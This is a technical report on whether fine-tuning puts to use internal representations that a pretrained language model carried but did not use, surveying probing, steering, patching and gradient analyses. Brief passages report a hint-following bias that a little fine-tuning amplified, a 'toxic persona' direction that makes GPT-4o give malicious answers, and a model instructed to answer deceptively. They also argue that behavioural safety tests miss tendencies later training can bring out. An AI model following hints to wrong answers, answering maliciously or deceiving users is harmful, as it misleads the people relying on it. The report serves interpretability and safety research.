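# Does fine-tuning put to use representations that the pretrained model carried but did not use?

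## What it means for a model to carry a representation without using it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers usually build one in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The second phase, fine-tuning, is any further training of that model, usually on far less data. It can turn a base model into a chat assistant or a system that reasons at length before it answers.

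A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. One explanation is that, after pretraining, the model's internal states already carry much information that has little or no effect on what it writes, and that fine-tuning puts some of this information to use. A closely related idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) summarises it as the view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it format and style. This hypothesis concerns where the knowledge comes from. It does not address whether the model used that knowledge before fine-tuning, and behaviour alone cannot settle that question.

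The question matters for safety testing because developers normally judge whether a model is safe to release, or to hand to customers who will fine-tune it, by testing what it does. If fine-tuning recruits representations that previously had no effect on behaviour, such tests cannot show what later training may bring out. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives a mild example. Models were given multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. In plain text, most of the base models followed the hints. In chat format, most of them rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so hints had few correct answers to change and the models appeared not to follow them. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was then fine-tuned on about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no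 hints. This raised its hint-following in chat format at least to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. A tester could have found this tendency before fine-tuning by changing the prompt format, but that would not reveal a representation that has no effect under any prompt.

### The main forms of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses to raise the probability of each response given its prompt. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that the method does not determine where the examples come from. People may write them, a stronger model may produce them, or a search program may find them.

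In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Its predictions serve as the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without the second network. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, taking the starting model as the reference point. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used for mathematics and code, a program checks the answer directly. Developers often use these methods in sequence. Tulu-3, one of the training pipelines that Gupta and colleagues studied, applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR.

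LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts which numbers may change, and it can be combined with any of these training signals. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Such a small correction is often enough, which is one reason to suspect that fine-tuning draws on what the model already contains.

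### Reading and changing internal states

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each input. At every token position, the model keeps a vector of activations called the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The vector after the last layer determines the next-token probabilities.

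Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in this space, meaning a vector v along which the activation h has a larger component when the property is present. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to find a direction for honesty. Researchers run the model on prompts that instruct it to be honest and on prompts that instruct it to lie, collect the activations, and subtract one set from the other to get a candidate direction.

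A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, "Decodability is not causality." To test for use, researchers have to intervene in the computation. In steering, they add αv to the activation h while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, and look for a change in behaviour. Ablation removes the component of h along v. Patching copies activations from one run into another.

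All of this requires a direction to test. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply candidates without labels. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation vector from a few items, called latents, in a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many latents as the vector has dimensions, and each latent has its own direction. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents.

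### Inert and quiet directions

A direction can be "unused" in two different senses. In the first, the model's activations vary along the direction, but this variation has no effect on later computation. In the second, the direction would affect the output if it were activated, but ordinary inputs don't activate it. Someone who observed only the model's ordinary behavior would conclude that neither direction does anything. Making the first one matter requires a new connection between the direction and later computation, whereas the second only needs to be activated.

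Activations vary along an inert direction, but changing them along it hardly alters the output. A quiet direction would alter the output if something activated it, but that rarely happens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) makes almost the same distinction for pairs of prompts. Its "causally disconnected" direction takes different values on the two prompts, but no later component responds to it. Its "dormant" direction could change the output in the relevant way but takes about the same value on both prompts. Perfectly disconnected directions exist inside a layer's feed-forward block, where a matrix W_out maps the hidden vector to fewer dimensions. Some directions v therefore satisfy W_out v = 0, and moving the hidden vector along them does not change the block's output.

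Some directions are both disconnected and dormant. Makelov and colleagues construct one by adding a disconnected direction to a dormant one, then patch along the sum. The disconnected component differs between the prompts, and the dormant component converts that difference into a change of output. The patch therefore appears to have found a variable that the model uses, although neither component produces the effect in normal operation. A direction may also be both if it is rarely active and, when active, affects only outputs other than the behaviour under study. Fine-tuning would then have to make the direction more active and connect it to the new behaviour.

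A direction in the residual stream can be more or less inert, depending on the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly small movements in each direction change the next-token probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may therefore matter on another, so a claim that a direction is inert needs to specify the prompts it covers.

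The amount of activity along a direction also doesn't show whether the model uses it. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine separately whether information is still represented, whether decisions still depend on it, and how much of the variation in activations it takes up. They pretrained small networks on artificial sequences whose hidden state had two parts, then fine-tuned them on a task that rewarded only one part. After supervised fine-tuning, the next-token-relevant portion of the unrewarded part was 98% as decodable as before, but decisions were only 15% as sensitive to the unrewarded part. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the starting model earned the same reward and fully preserved that sensitivity. The unrewarded part's share of the variation fell under nearly every method, whether or not decisions still depended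 on it. So fine-tuning can also do the reverse of recruitment, by making a model largely stop using a representation it still carries.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) divides activations into a "live" and a "quiet" part according to how strongly each affects later layers on average. The "quiet" part is close to what this report calls inert.

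### Five accounts of what fine-tuning does

Suppose that fine-tuning produces a behaviour B that the base model seldom or never showed. At least five accounts could explain this, and they predict different measurements.

| Account | Base model | Steering the base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect an inert direction | A probe reads the property, and activations vary along the direction | B does not appear | The same steering now produces B; activity along the direction is much as before |
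| Activate a quiet direction | The direction is rarely active on ordinary prompts | B appears | The direction is active on ordinary prompts, and ablating it removes B |
| Reweight a direction in use | B occurs at a low rate, and ablating the direction lowers that rate | B becomes more frequent | B is common and runs through the same components |
| Reshape an old direction | A probe reads a related property | B appears weakly, or a relative of B does | The direction has turned, or different inputs activate it; the old probe transfers poorly |
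| Build a new direction | No probe beats its controls | No direction taken from the fine-tuned model produces B | The direction exists in the fine-tuned model only |

Steering clearly separates the first two accounts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard example of a quiet direction, the "toxic persona" latent. Steering along it makes GPT-4o give malicious answers before any harmful fine-tuning, though GPT-4o is already a chat model, not a base model. Steering cannot distinguish a direction that fine-tuning connected from one that it created, because the base model should not respond in either case. That distinction depends on the probe, and controls matter because a flexible enough probe can compute a property that the model itself never computed.

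Laubrock's work on negated statements illustrates the first account well. The task is to judge whether a sentence containing "not" is true. In every model, probes recovered whether the statement was true with accuracy at or near ceiling, and they did so at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Several base models still gave answers that didn't match this information, and later training fixed them. To locate the fix, Laubrock swapped internal states between models from before and after that training. From mid-depth onward, the fix was at the positions after the statement, which suggests a change in how the model reads the information out. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined. This looks like connection with some reshaping, and there is no reason to expect real training runs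 to follow a single account.

Reweighting has the clearest mathematics. Many forms of reinforcement learning maximise the reward R minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model p₀. Li and Liu set out the known solution, in which the new probability of a response y is proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies probabilities that already exist. If the starting model gives one response a thousand times less often than another, a reward advantage of 0.69 makes the two equally common when β = 0.1, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. A slightly larger advantage makes the rare response dominant, so a gradual change in training can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

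A language model gives nearly every string some probability above zero, so "it could already do this" is true of almost any behaviour. Li and Liu therefore count a behaviour as already available only if the model can produce it within a finite budget of sampling and search. We can test whether B meets this standard by drawing many responses from the base model and checking whether B appears. But the formula describes only outputs, not the mechanism that produces them. If B appears once in ten thousand samples, the cause may be a direction that is usually inactive, and training may make B more frequent by activating that direction more often. In that case, the second and third accounts differ only in how infrequent B must be to count as rare.

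The evidence is divided on whether fine-tuning builds new features. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, a feature with zero strength at the start of fine-tuning stays at zero, so training can only exploit or distort features already present. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports many features almost unique to the fine-tuned model after supervised training, and comparatively few after reinforcement learning. The theorem depends on its simplifications, and a feature that appears only in the fine-tuned model could have grown from something faint in the base model.

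### No effect on one behaviour, or no effect at all

Most experiments on "inert" directions show less than the word "inert" suggests. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a base model's activations that makes the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack (abandon one line of reasoning and try another) but never makes the base model do so. This doesn't show that the direction has no effect on the base model's output, because the test counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", and steering might have changed much else. Ward and colleagues conjecture that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the base model uses differently.

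A direction can have little effect on one task and still affect another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, split the representation of a concept in the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 into a part aligned with words the model is disposed to say and a remainder. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped in a different item along one part or the other. Swaps along the first part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Most of a concept's representation therefore has little effect on naming it. Yet when the model continued a passage written in the past tense, it used information about the tense to choose past-tense words,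 even though the word "past" did not appear among the concepts it was ready to name.

If the base model already uses a direction for something other than B, fine-tuning that ties the direction to B gives it a second use. Showing that the base model did not use the direction at all would require steering the model along it on many kinds of prompts and measuring the whole change in next-token probabilities, instead of counting instances of B.

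## Measuring whether a representation affects the output

Researchers train a probe after the model itself is trained, so the model's later layers may use the combination of activations that the probe reads, a different combination that carries the same information, or neither. A probe can still help forecast what fine-tuning will change, because a forecast needs only a correlation, but showing that the model uses a representation requires an intervention.

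### Removing what a probe finds

In an early test of this kind, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) removed information about a grammatical property from BERT's activations and checked whether the model got worse. BERT is a language model that learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it relied on, then repeated both steps on what remained until no probe could do better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

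With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity type | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
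| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The probe for phrase starts was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing everything it could find did no harm. Part of speech was about as easy to read, and removing it did a lot of harm. The top row shows why the control is needed. The fall from 94% to 7% does not show that BERT depends on grammatical relations, because removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting as many random directions does almost as much damage.

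In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-end information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that information that doesn't affect predictions on one kind of input can affect them on another.

A representation can also affect the output even when probes decode it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In its middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the image patches that contained objects, yet copying one such patch's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations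 did not change the answer, probably because the model had already moved the count to the position from which it answers. This was one small model on synthetic images, but language models also pass information between positions, so a probe may find information at a position where no later layer uses it.

Only some of what a probe reads may affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a published truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google chat model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the top 100 appeared on both lists. Ablating latents that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high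 only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, latents high on both lists flipped 12% of answers and those high only for the probe flipped 8.5%. The latents that ranked high only for the probe therefore clearly affected the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which latents mattered most.

### When a model contains an answer it does not give

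A probe can find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a chat model with 0.6 billion parameters, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the model scored 50% because it answered YES every time. A linear probe scored 89.8% when tested on logical structures absent from its training data.

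Villuri and colleagues found that the model's output already contained most of the information that the probe had detected. They measured this with logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, by subtracting the logit for NO from the logit for YES. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, this margin was higher for the valid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for the probe's score. But every margin was above zero, so the model always answered YES. Subtracting a constant from the margins, which the researchers fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by shifting the margins in the same way.

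The representation of validity therefore already affected the output. It changed the probability of YES on every trial but never changed which answer was most probable. Fine-tuning could raise this model's accuracy from 50% to 81% by adjusting a single number, and anyone who only counted answers would mistake the result for a new ability. To claim that fine-tuning connected an inert direction to the output, a researcher first has to show that the direction did not already affect the relevant logits.

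*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger candidate for an unused representation. The prompts assigned words to named keys, inserted a few hundred tokens of filler, and asked for the word belonging to the first key. With 256 tokens of filler, the base model Qwen2.5-3B was right 20% of the time. On the trials where it named a wrong word from the list, a probe on the last layer picked the right one out of about 50 in 74% of cases, against 2% by chance. A single threshold cannot explain this gap, because the model's logits ranked a wrong word first. But the representation of the right word may still have raised that word's logit, just not enough to outrank a competitor. Karim and colleagues found by patching that late attention layers tended to restore the right word and late feed-forward blocks tended to corrupt it, which looks more like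 competition between components than like an unused representation. They did not steer along the probe's directions, which would have been the direct test.

A probe may also compute part of the result it appears to read from the activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the correct result of a sum when the model's answer was wrong. But the activations also contain the numbers to be added, so a probe might learn to add them. The paper favors an intermediate interpretation, in which the model holds partial, noisy information about the result and the probe refines it.

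### The sensitivity of the output to every direction

Ablation and steering test only the directions a researcher has thought of. Shafran and Geva use a measure that covers all directions at once for a given prompt and layer.

Let h be the activation, z the logits that the remaining layers compute from it, and p the resulting next-token probabilities. Steering changes h to h + αv, where v has length 1. If the change is small, the logits change by

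Δz ≈ αJv,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. The new probability of token i is p_i·exp(Δz_i), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, then works out as

KL = log Σ p_i·exp(Δz_i) − Σ p_i·Δz_i.

Expanding this for small Δz, the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of Δz across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In matrix form that variance is Δzᵀ F Δz, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is also the matrix of derivatives of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Substituting αJv for Δz gives

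KL ≈ (α²/2) · vᵀ G v, where G = Jᵀ F J.

According to the formula, a direction matters if moving along it raises some logits relative to others and those tokens already had an appreciable probability. Suppose there are two tokens, and steering raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. If the tokens were equally likely, the KL divergence is about 0.005. If one of them already had 99% of the probability, it is about 0.0002, which is about 25 times smaller. The same direction can therefore have a much smaller effect on the output in a context where the model is already confident.

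Shafran and Geva compared this prediction with the actual change in output for 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128, and found close agreement. They then measured how many directions the sensitivity is spread over. The eigenvalues λ of G give the sensitivity along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The median effective dimension was 24.8 for Gemma-2-9B, 47.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, 30.1 for Mistral-7B and 23.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the residual stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in late layers.

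The eigenvalues tail off gradually, so an effective dimension of 47 does not mean that the other 4,000 or so directions in Llama have no effect. For a sense of scale, if 47 directions shared all the sensitivity equally, a random direction would on average produce about 1% as much KL divergence as one of the 47 at the same strength. A researcher would have to push about nine times as far along the random direction to get the same KL divergence.

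The sensitive directions also differ from one context to another. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most efficiently promotes words expressing the concept at a particular point in a text. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction computed for one text kept only 10 to 40% of its alignment with the concept when used in the other.

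Low sensitivity is only one reason why steering might fail to produce a behaviour. For small α, the change in the total probability of the words that express a concept is α times

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where r is 1 for those words and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by p. The first factor is the sensitivity from before, since its square is vᵀ G v. The second is small if the concept's words are very improbable in this context. The third is small or negative if v promotes other words instead. In a test on 16,000 passages, low sensitivity cut the effect of steering by 84% and a low second factor cut it by 95%, while a low correlation could make steering suppress the concept.

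### Why the comparison needs random directions

These results weaken a common form of evidence for recruitment, in which a direction has almost no effect on the base model but a clear effect after fine-tuning. Nearly all directions have little effect in any one context, so we should expect almost no effect on the base model even from a direction chosen at random. Any direction that fine-tuning came to use was probably nearly inert on most prompts before, and its earlier inertness is weak evidence of what made it suitable.

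Fine-tuning that makes a behaviour more common raises the probability of its characteristic words, and this alone makes steering more effective. If those words go from a probability of 0.1% to 10%, the same small increase in their logits adds about 90 times as much probability. Many directions could then seem to have become able to produce the behaviour, even if later layers respond to them exactly as before. Shafran and Geva note a similar effect within a single model, where even random directions tend to promote a concept in texts that already express it.

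A researcher can guard against both problems by also steering the pretrained and fine-tuned models along many random directions at the same strength. The evidence for recruitment is how much more the chosen direction's effect grew after fine-tuning than the random directions' effects did. Measuring changes in logits as well as probabilities helps to distinguish a new connection from a behaviour that has only become more likely.

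Random directions are a weak baseline, however. Shafran and Geva found that the median sensitivity, σ(Jv), was 90% higher for directions obtained by subtracting average activations than for random directions, and 38% higher for probe directions. The models had not been fine-tuned for the concepts tested. A direction derived from data will therefore usually have a higher sensitivity than a random one, even if fine-tuning did nothing to it. A fairer comparison would also include directions for unrelated concepts, found by the same method.

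The excess over random also shows that probes capture some directions the model uses, along with many that hardly affect its output. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to the 128 most sensitive directions, median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

### Patching that wakes a dormant pathway

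Makelov and colleagues use a network small enough to check by hand to show how patching along the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant direction can mislead. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first value is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed, so only the third value carries x to the output.

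When x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and when x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first. The runs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected first value, but moving the activation along it changes the second value too. The patched hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes from 1 to 5, as if we had patched the place where the network stores x, even though the third value is unchanged.

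The same thing can happen in a language model. Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, unfinished sentences to complete. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands something to someone, and the model must name that person. The right continuation is "Mary". The researchers used an optimiser to search for a direction that carries the order of the two names. One search covered a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The direction it found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average.

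Three checks exposed it. First, the block's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of its 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in that space, the effect fell to 13.5%. Second, they patched the entire block, which should work at least as well if the block carries the information, but the effect was −8%. Third, activations along the removed part of the direction distinguished the two name orders much better than activations along the part that could affect the output. A direction from the residual stream passed the first two checks. Its effect was 141% at first, 128% after they removed the part that the main attention heads for this task do not read, and 124% when they patched the whole residual stream.

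Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations generally vary in the ignored space, so a direction that the model really uses will often have a part there and may fail the first check. Their example is the third hidden value in the small network. After they remove its ignored part, patching has only 20% of its former effect. But that figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, patching regains its full effect. The same is true for the remainder of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because only one combination of the hidden values reaches the output. The small network therefore cannot show whether the first check works.

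Wu and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that the misleading direction in GPT-2 changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. The whole-block patch seems the most informative of the three checks because it does not depend on how anyone divides the direction.

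Later work has tried to establish how common the problem is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathways" for units, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour under an intervention. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models so that they could switch the pathways off and see which successful interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify these interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the patched activations tended to be closer to natural ones when the intervention worked through a planted pathway than when it worked properly.

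Liu and Chen got better results with a test further along in the computation. They forced every later feed-forward neuron to stay within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then checked how much of the decision remained. This usually identified the planted pathways if they drove individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

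In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal and then used an optimiser to find another. Ordinary patching may therefore be fairly safe, while directions found by optimisation need more scrutiny. The test would miss less visible pathways, so these rates are lower bounds.

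Fine-tuning could bring a dormant pathway into use. Makelov and colleagues also studied a method for editing facts in GPT-2 XL, which adds a matrix abᵀ to a feed-forward block's output matrix. They found that the edit often has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a direction with a large ignored part, which may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The matrix abᵀ has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction. The vector b can pick up variation that the block previously ignored, and a can write it along a direction that later layers respond to. A patch that works this way is misleading about the original model, but if training makes the equivalent change to the weights, the pathway becomes part of how the fine-tuned model works.

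## What mathematical models of fine-tuning predict

Nearly all fine-tuning uses gradient descent to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. Each step changes every weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the loss. Gradient descent affects inert and quiet directions differently, and a two-layer linear network is enough to show how.

Let x be the input. Each row of a matrix B computes one feature of x, and a vector v of readout weights combines the features into the output:

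f(x) = v·(Bx).

Feature i has activity bᵢ·x, where bᵢ is the i-th row of B, and it contributes to the output with weight vᵢ. A feature is inert if bᵢ is nonzero but vᵢ = 0, and quiet if bᵢ = 0 but vᵢ is nonzero.

Take the loss L = ½(f − y)², where y is the correct output. Its derivative with respect to f is f − y. The derivative of f is bᵢ·x with respect to vᵢ, and vᵢx with respect to bᵢ. The chain rule therefore gives

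∂L/∂v = (f − y)Bx and ∂L/∂B = (f − y)v xᵀ.

In a two-layer network, the gradient for each layer has the other layer's weights as a factor. So a readout weight changes only if its feature is active on the training inputs, and a feature changes only if its readout weight is already nonzero.

### One training step by hand

Suppose x = (1, 1), y = 2, and the learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.1. Feature 1 has the row (1, 0) in B and readout weight 1. Feature 2 starts in one of three states. In all three, the output f is 1 at first, so f − y = −1, and the first step adds 0.1·Bx to v and 0.1·v xᵀ to B.

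| Feature 2 at the start | Row before | Readout weight before | Row after | Readout weight after | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.42 |
| Quiet | (0, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1.52 |
| Neither active nor read | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.32 |

Feature 1 contributes 1.32 to the new output each time, and feature 2 supplies the rest.

After the first step, the readout uses the inert feature, feature 2, but the feature itself has not changed. It still measures the second coordinate of the input, so the changed behaviour on new inputs depends on that coordinate. Feature 2's row starts to move on the second step, because its readout weight is no longer zero, but only by about 0.006 per entry, compared with 0.064 for feature 1.

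Fine-tuning makes the quiet feature's row a multiple of the training input, so the feature now responds to inputs that resemble (1, 1) and not to (1, −1). Its effect on the output comes from pretraining, but the fine-tuning data determine when it is active. For an inert feature, pretraining determined when it is active, and fine-tuning gives it an effect on the output.

In the last row of the table, both gradients for feature 2 are zero and stay zero throughout training. Trained networks rarely contain exact zeros, so suppose instead that feature 2 starts with tiny weights. Each step then multiplies them by at most about 1 + 0.14e, where e is the remaining error. Feature 1 reduces that error from 1 to below 0.05 in five steps, so feature 2's weights grow by only about 40% during training. A feature that starts with tiny weights becomes strong only if the stronger features cannot remove all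 the error.

### New readouts and changed features

For a small step, the output on the training example moves towards y by the learning rate times the error times

Σ [(bᵢ·x)² + vᵢ²|x|²].

The first term comes from changes in the readout of active features, and the second from changes in features that the output already reads. Fine-tuning brings an inert feature into use through the first term and a quiet feature through the second.

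*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) computed the equivalent of both terms for RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT, after attaching a new classifier to it. On one small dataset about sentence meaning, changes to the features made up about 20% of the initial change in output under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.04% under LoRA. Almost all the rest came from using features that the model already computed.

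The set-up favours this result, so it is weaker support for connecting inert directions than it looks. No feature has an established influence on a new classifier's labels, so every feature starts out roughly inert for that task, even if the model used it for something else. The new classifier's weights were also small, which kept the second term small because it depends on their square. When Tomihari and Sato trained the classifier first, its norm (overall size) rose from about 1 to 25, and changes to the features then accounted for nearly all of the initial change in output. A model that learns to chat keeps its pretrained output layer, so the 20% figure probably doesn't apply to it.

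### Feature distortion

The gradient for B is always a multiple of xᵀ, so training changes how B responds to inputs that overlap with the training inputs, but not to inputs perpendicular to them. The readout, however, applies to every input. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that this mismatch can make a fine-tuned model worse on unfamiliar data.

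A network with one feature illustrates the problem. Suppose the correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂), pretraining supplies the ideal feature b = (1, 1), and the readout weight v starts at 1. The only training example is x = (1, 0), with y = 2. If training takes small steps, v and the first entry of b receive equal updates, so both rise to √2 and their product is the required 2. The second entry of b stays at 1, so the network outputs 1.41 instead of 2 on the new input (0, 1). If we freeze b and train only v, v rises to 2 and the network is right on both inputs.

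Linear probing trains only a new readout on frozen features. This is the same procedure as fitting a probe, except that the probe's output becomes the model's answer. Kumar and colleagues studied linear networks with a random initial readout and more input dimensions than the training data cover. They proved that fine-tuning these networks leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, even if the pretrained features are perfect. Linear probing has no such error when the features are perfect.

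They tested the prediction on image classifiers, with ten test sets that differed from the training data. One experiment trained on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

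Linear probing came within about 2 points of fine-tuning on familiar data, so new readouts of existing features were enough to achieve most of the performance there. On unfamiliar data, linear probing was about 7 points better. Stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar data to choose the stopping point. Fine-tuning performed better when the pretrained features were poorer, and when the new test images closely resembled the training images.

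The theory was less accurate about the features. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of animal by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones moved almost 90% as far. Photographs of brown bears and black bears are far from perpendicular, and a deep network processes both with shared weights, so training on one kind also moves the features of the other.

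### Training the readout first

Kumar and colleagues proposed the remedy shown in the last row of the accuracy table. In the one-feature network, training v first removes the error, so later fine-tuning does not change b. In the animal experiment, training in this order reduced the movement of the features to about 0.001.

Tomihari and Sato found much the same in RoBERTa on text classification. Training the classifier first changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did and gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It also helped LoRA, where the features moved 4.6 units instead of 10.6 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They also gave a second reason the method works. Changes in the features are proportional to the size of the classifier's weights, while the resulting changes in output are proportional to the square of that size. When the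 weights are large, the features therefore need to change only a little to fit the data.

Training the readout first is less effective when the task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a nonlinear network that has learned all but one of a task's features and must learn the last. The network also has a spare neuron with tiny weights that point in a random direction. A readout trained on the old features gives them the wrong weights, because they have to compensate for the missing one. Later fine-tuning distorts the old features as it corrects those weights. In simulations with 20 old features, training the readout first led to about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning.

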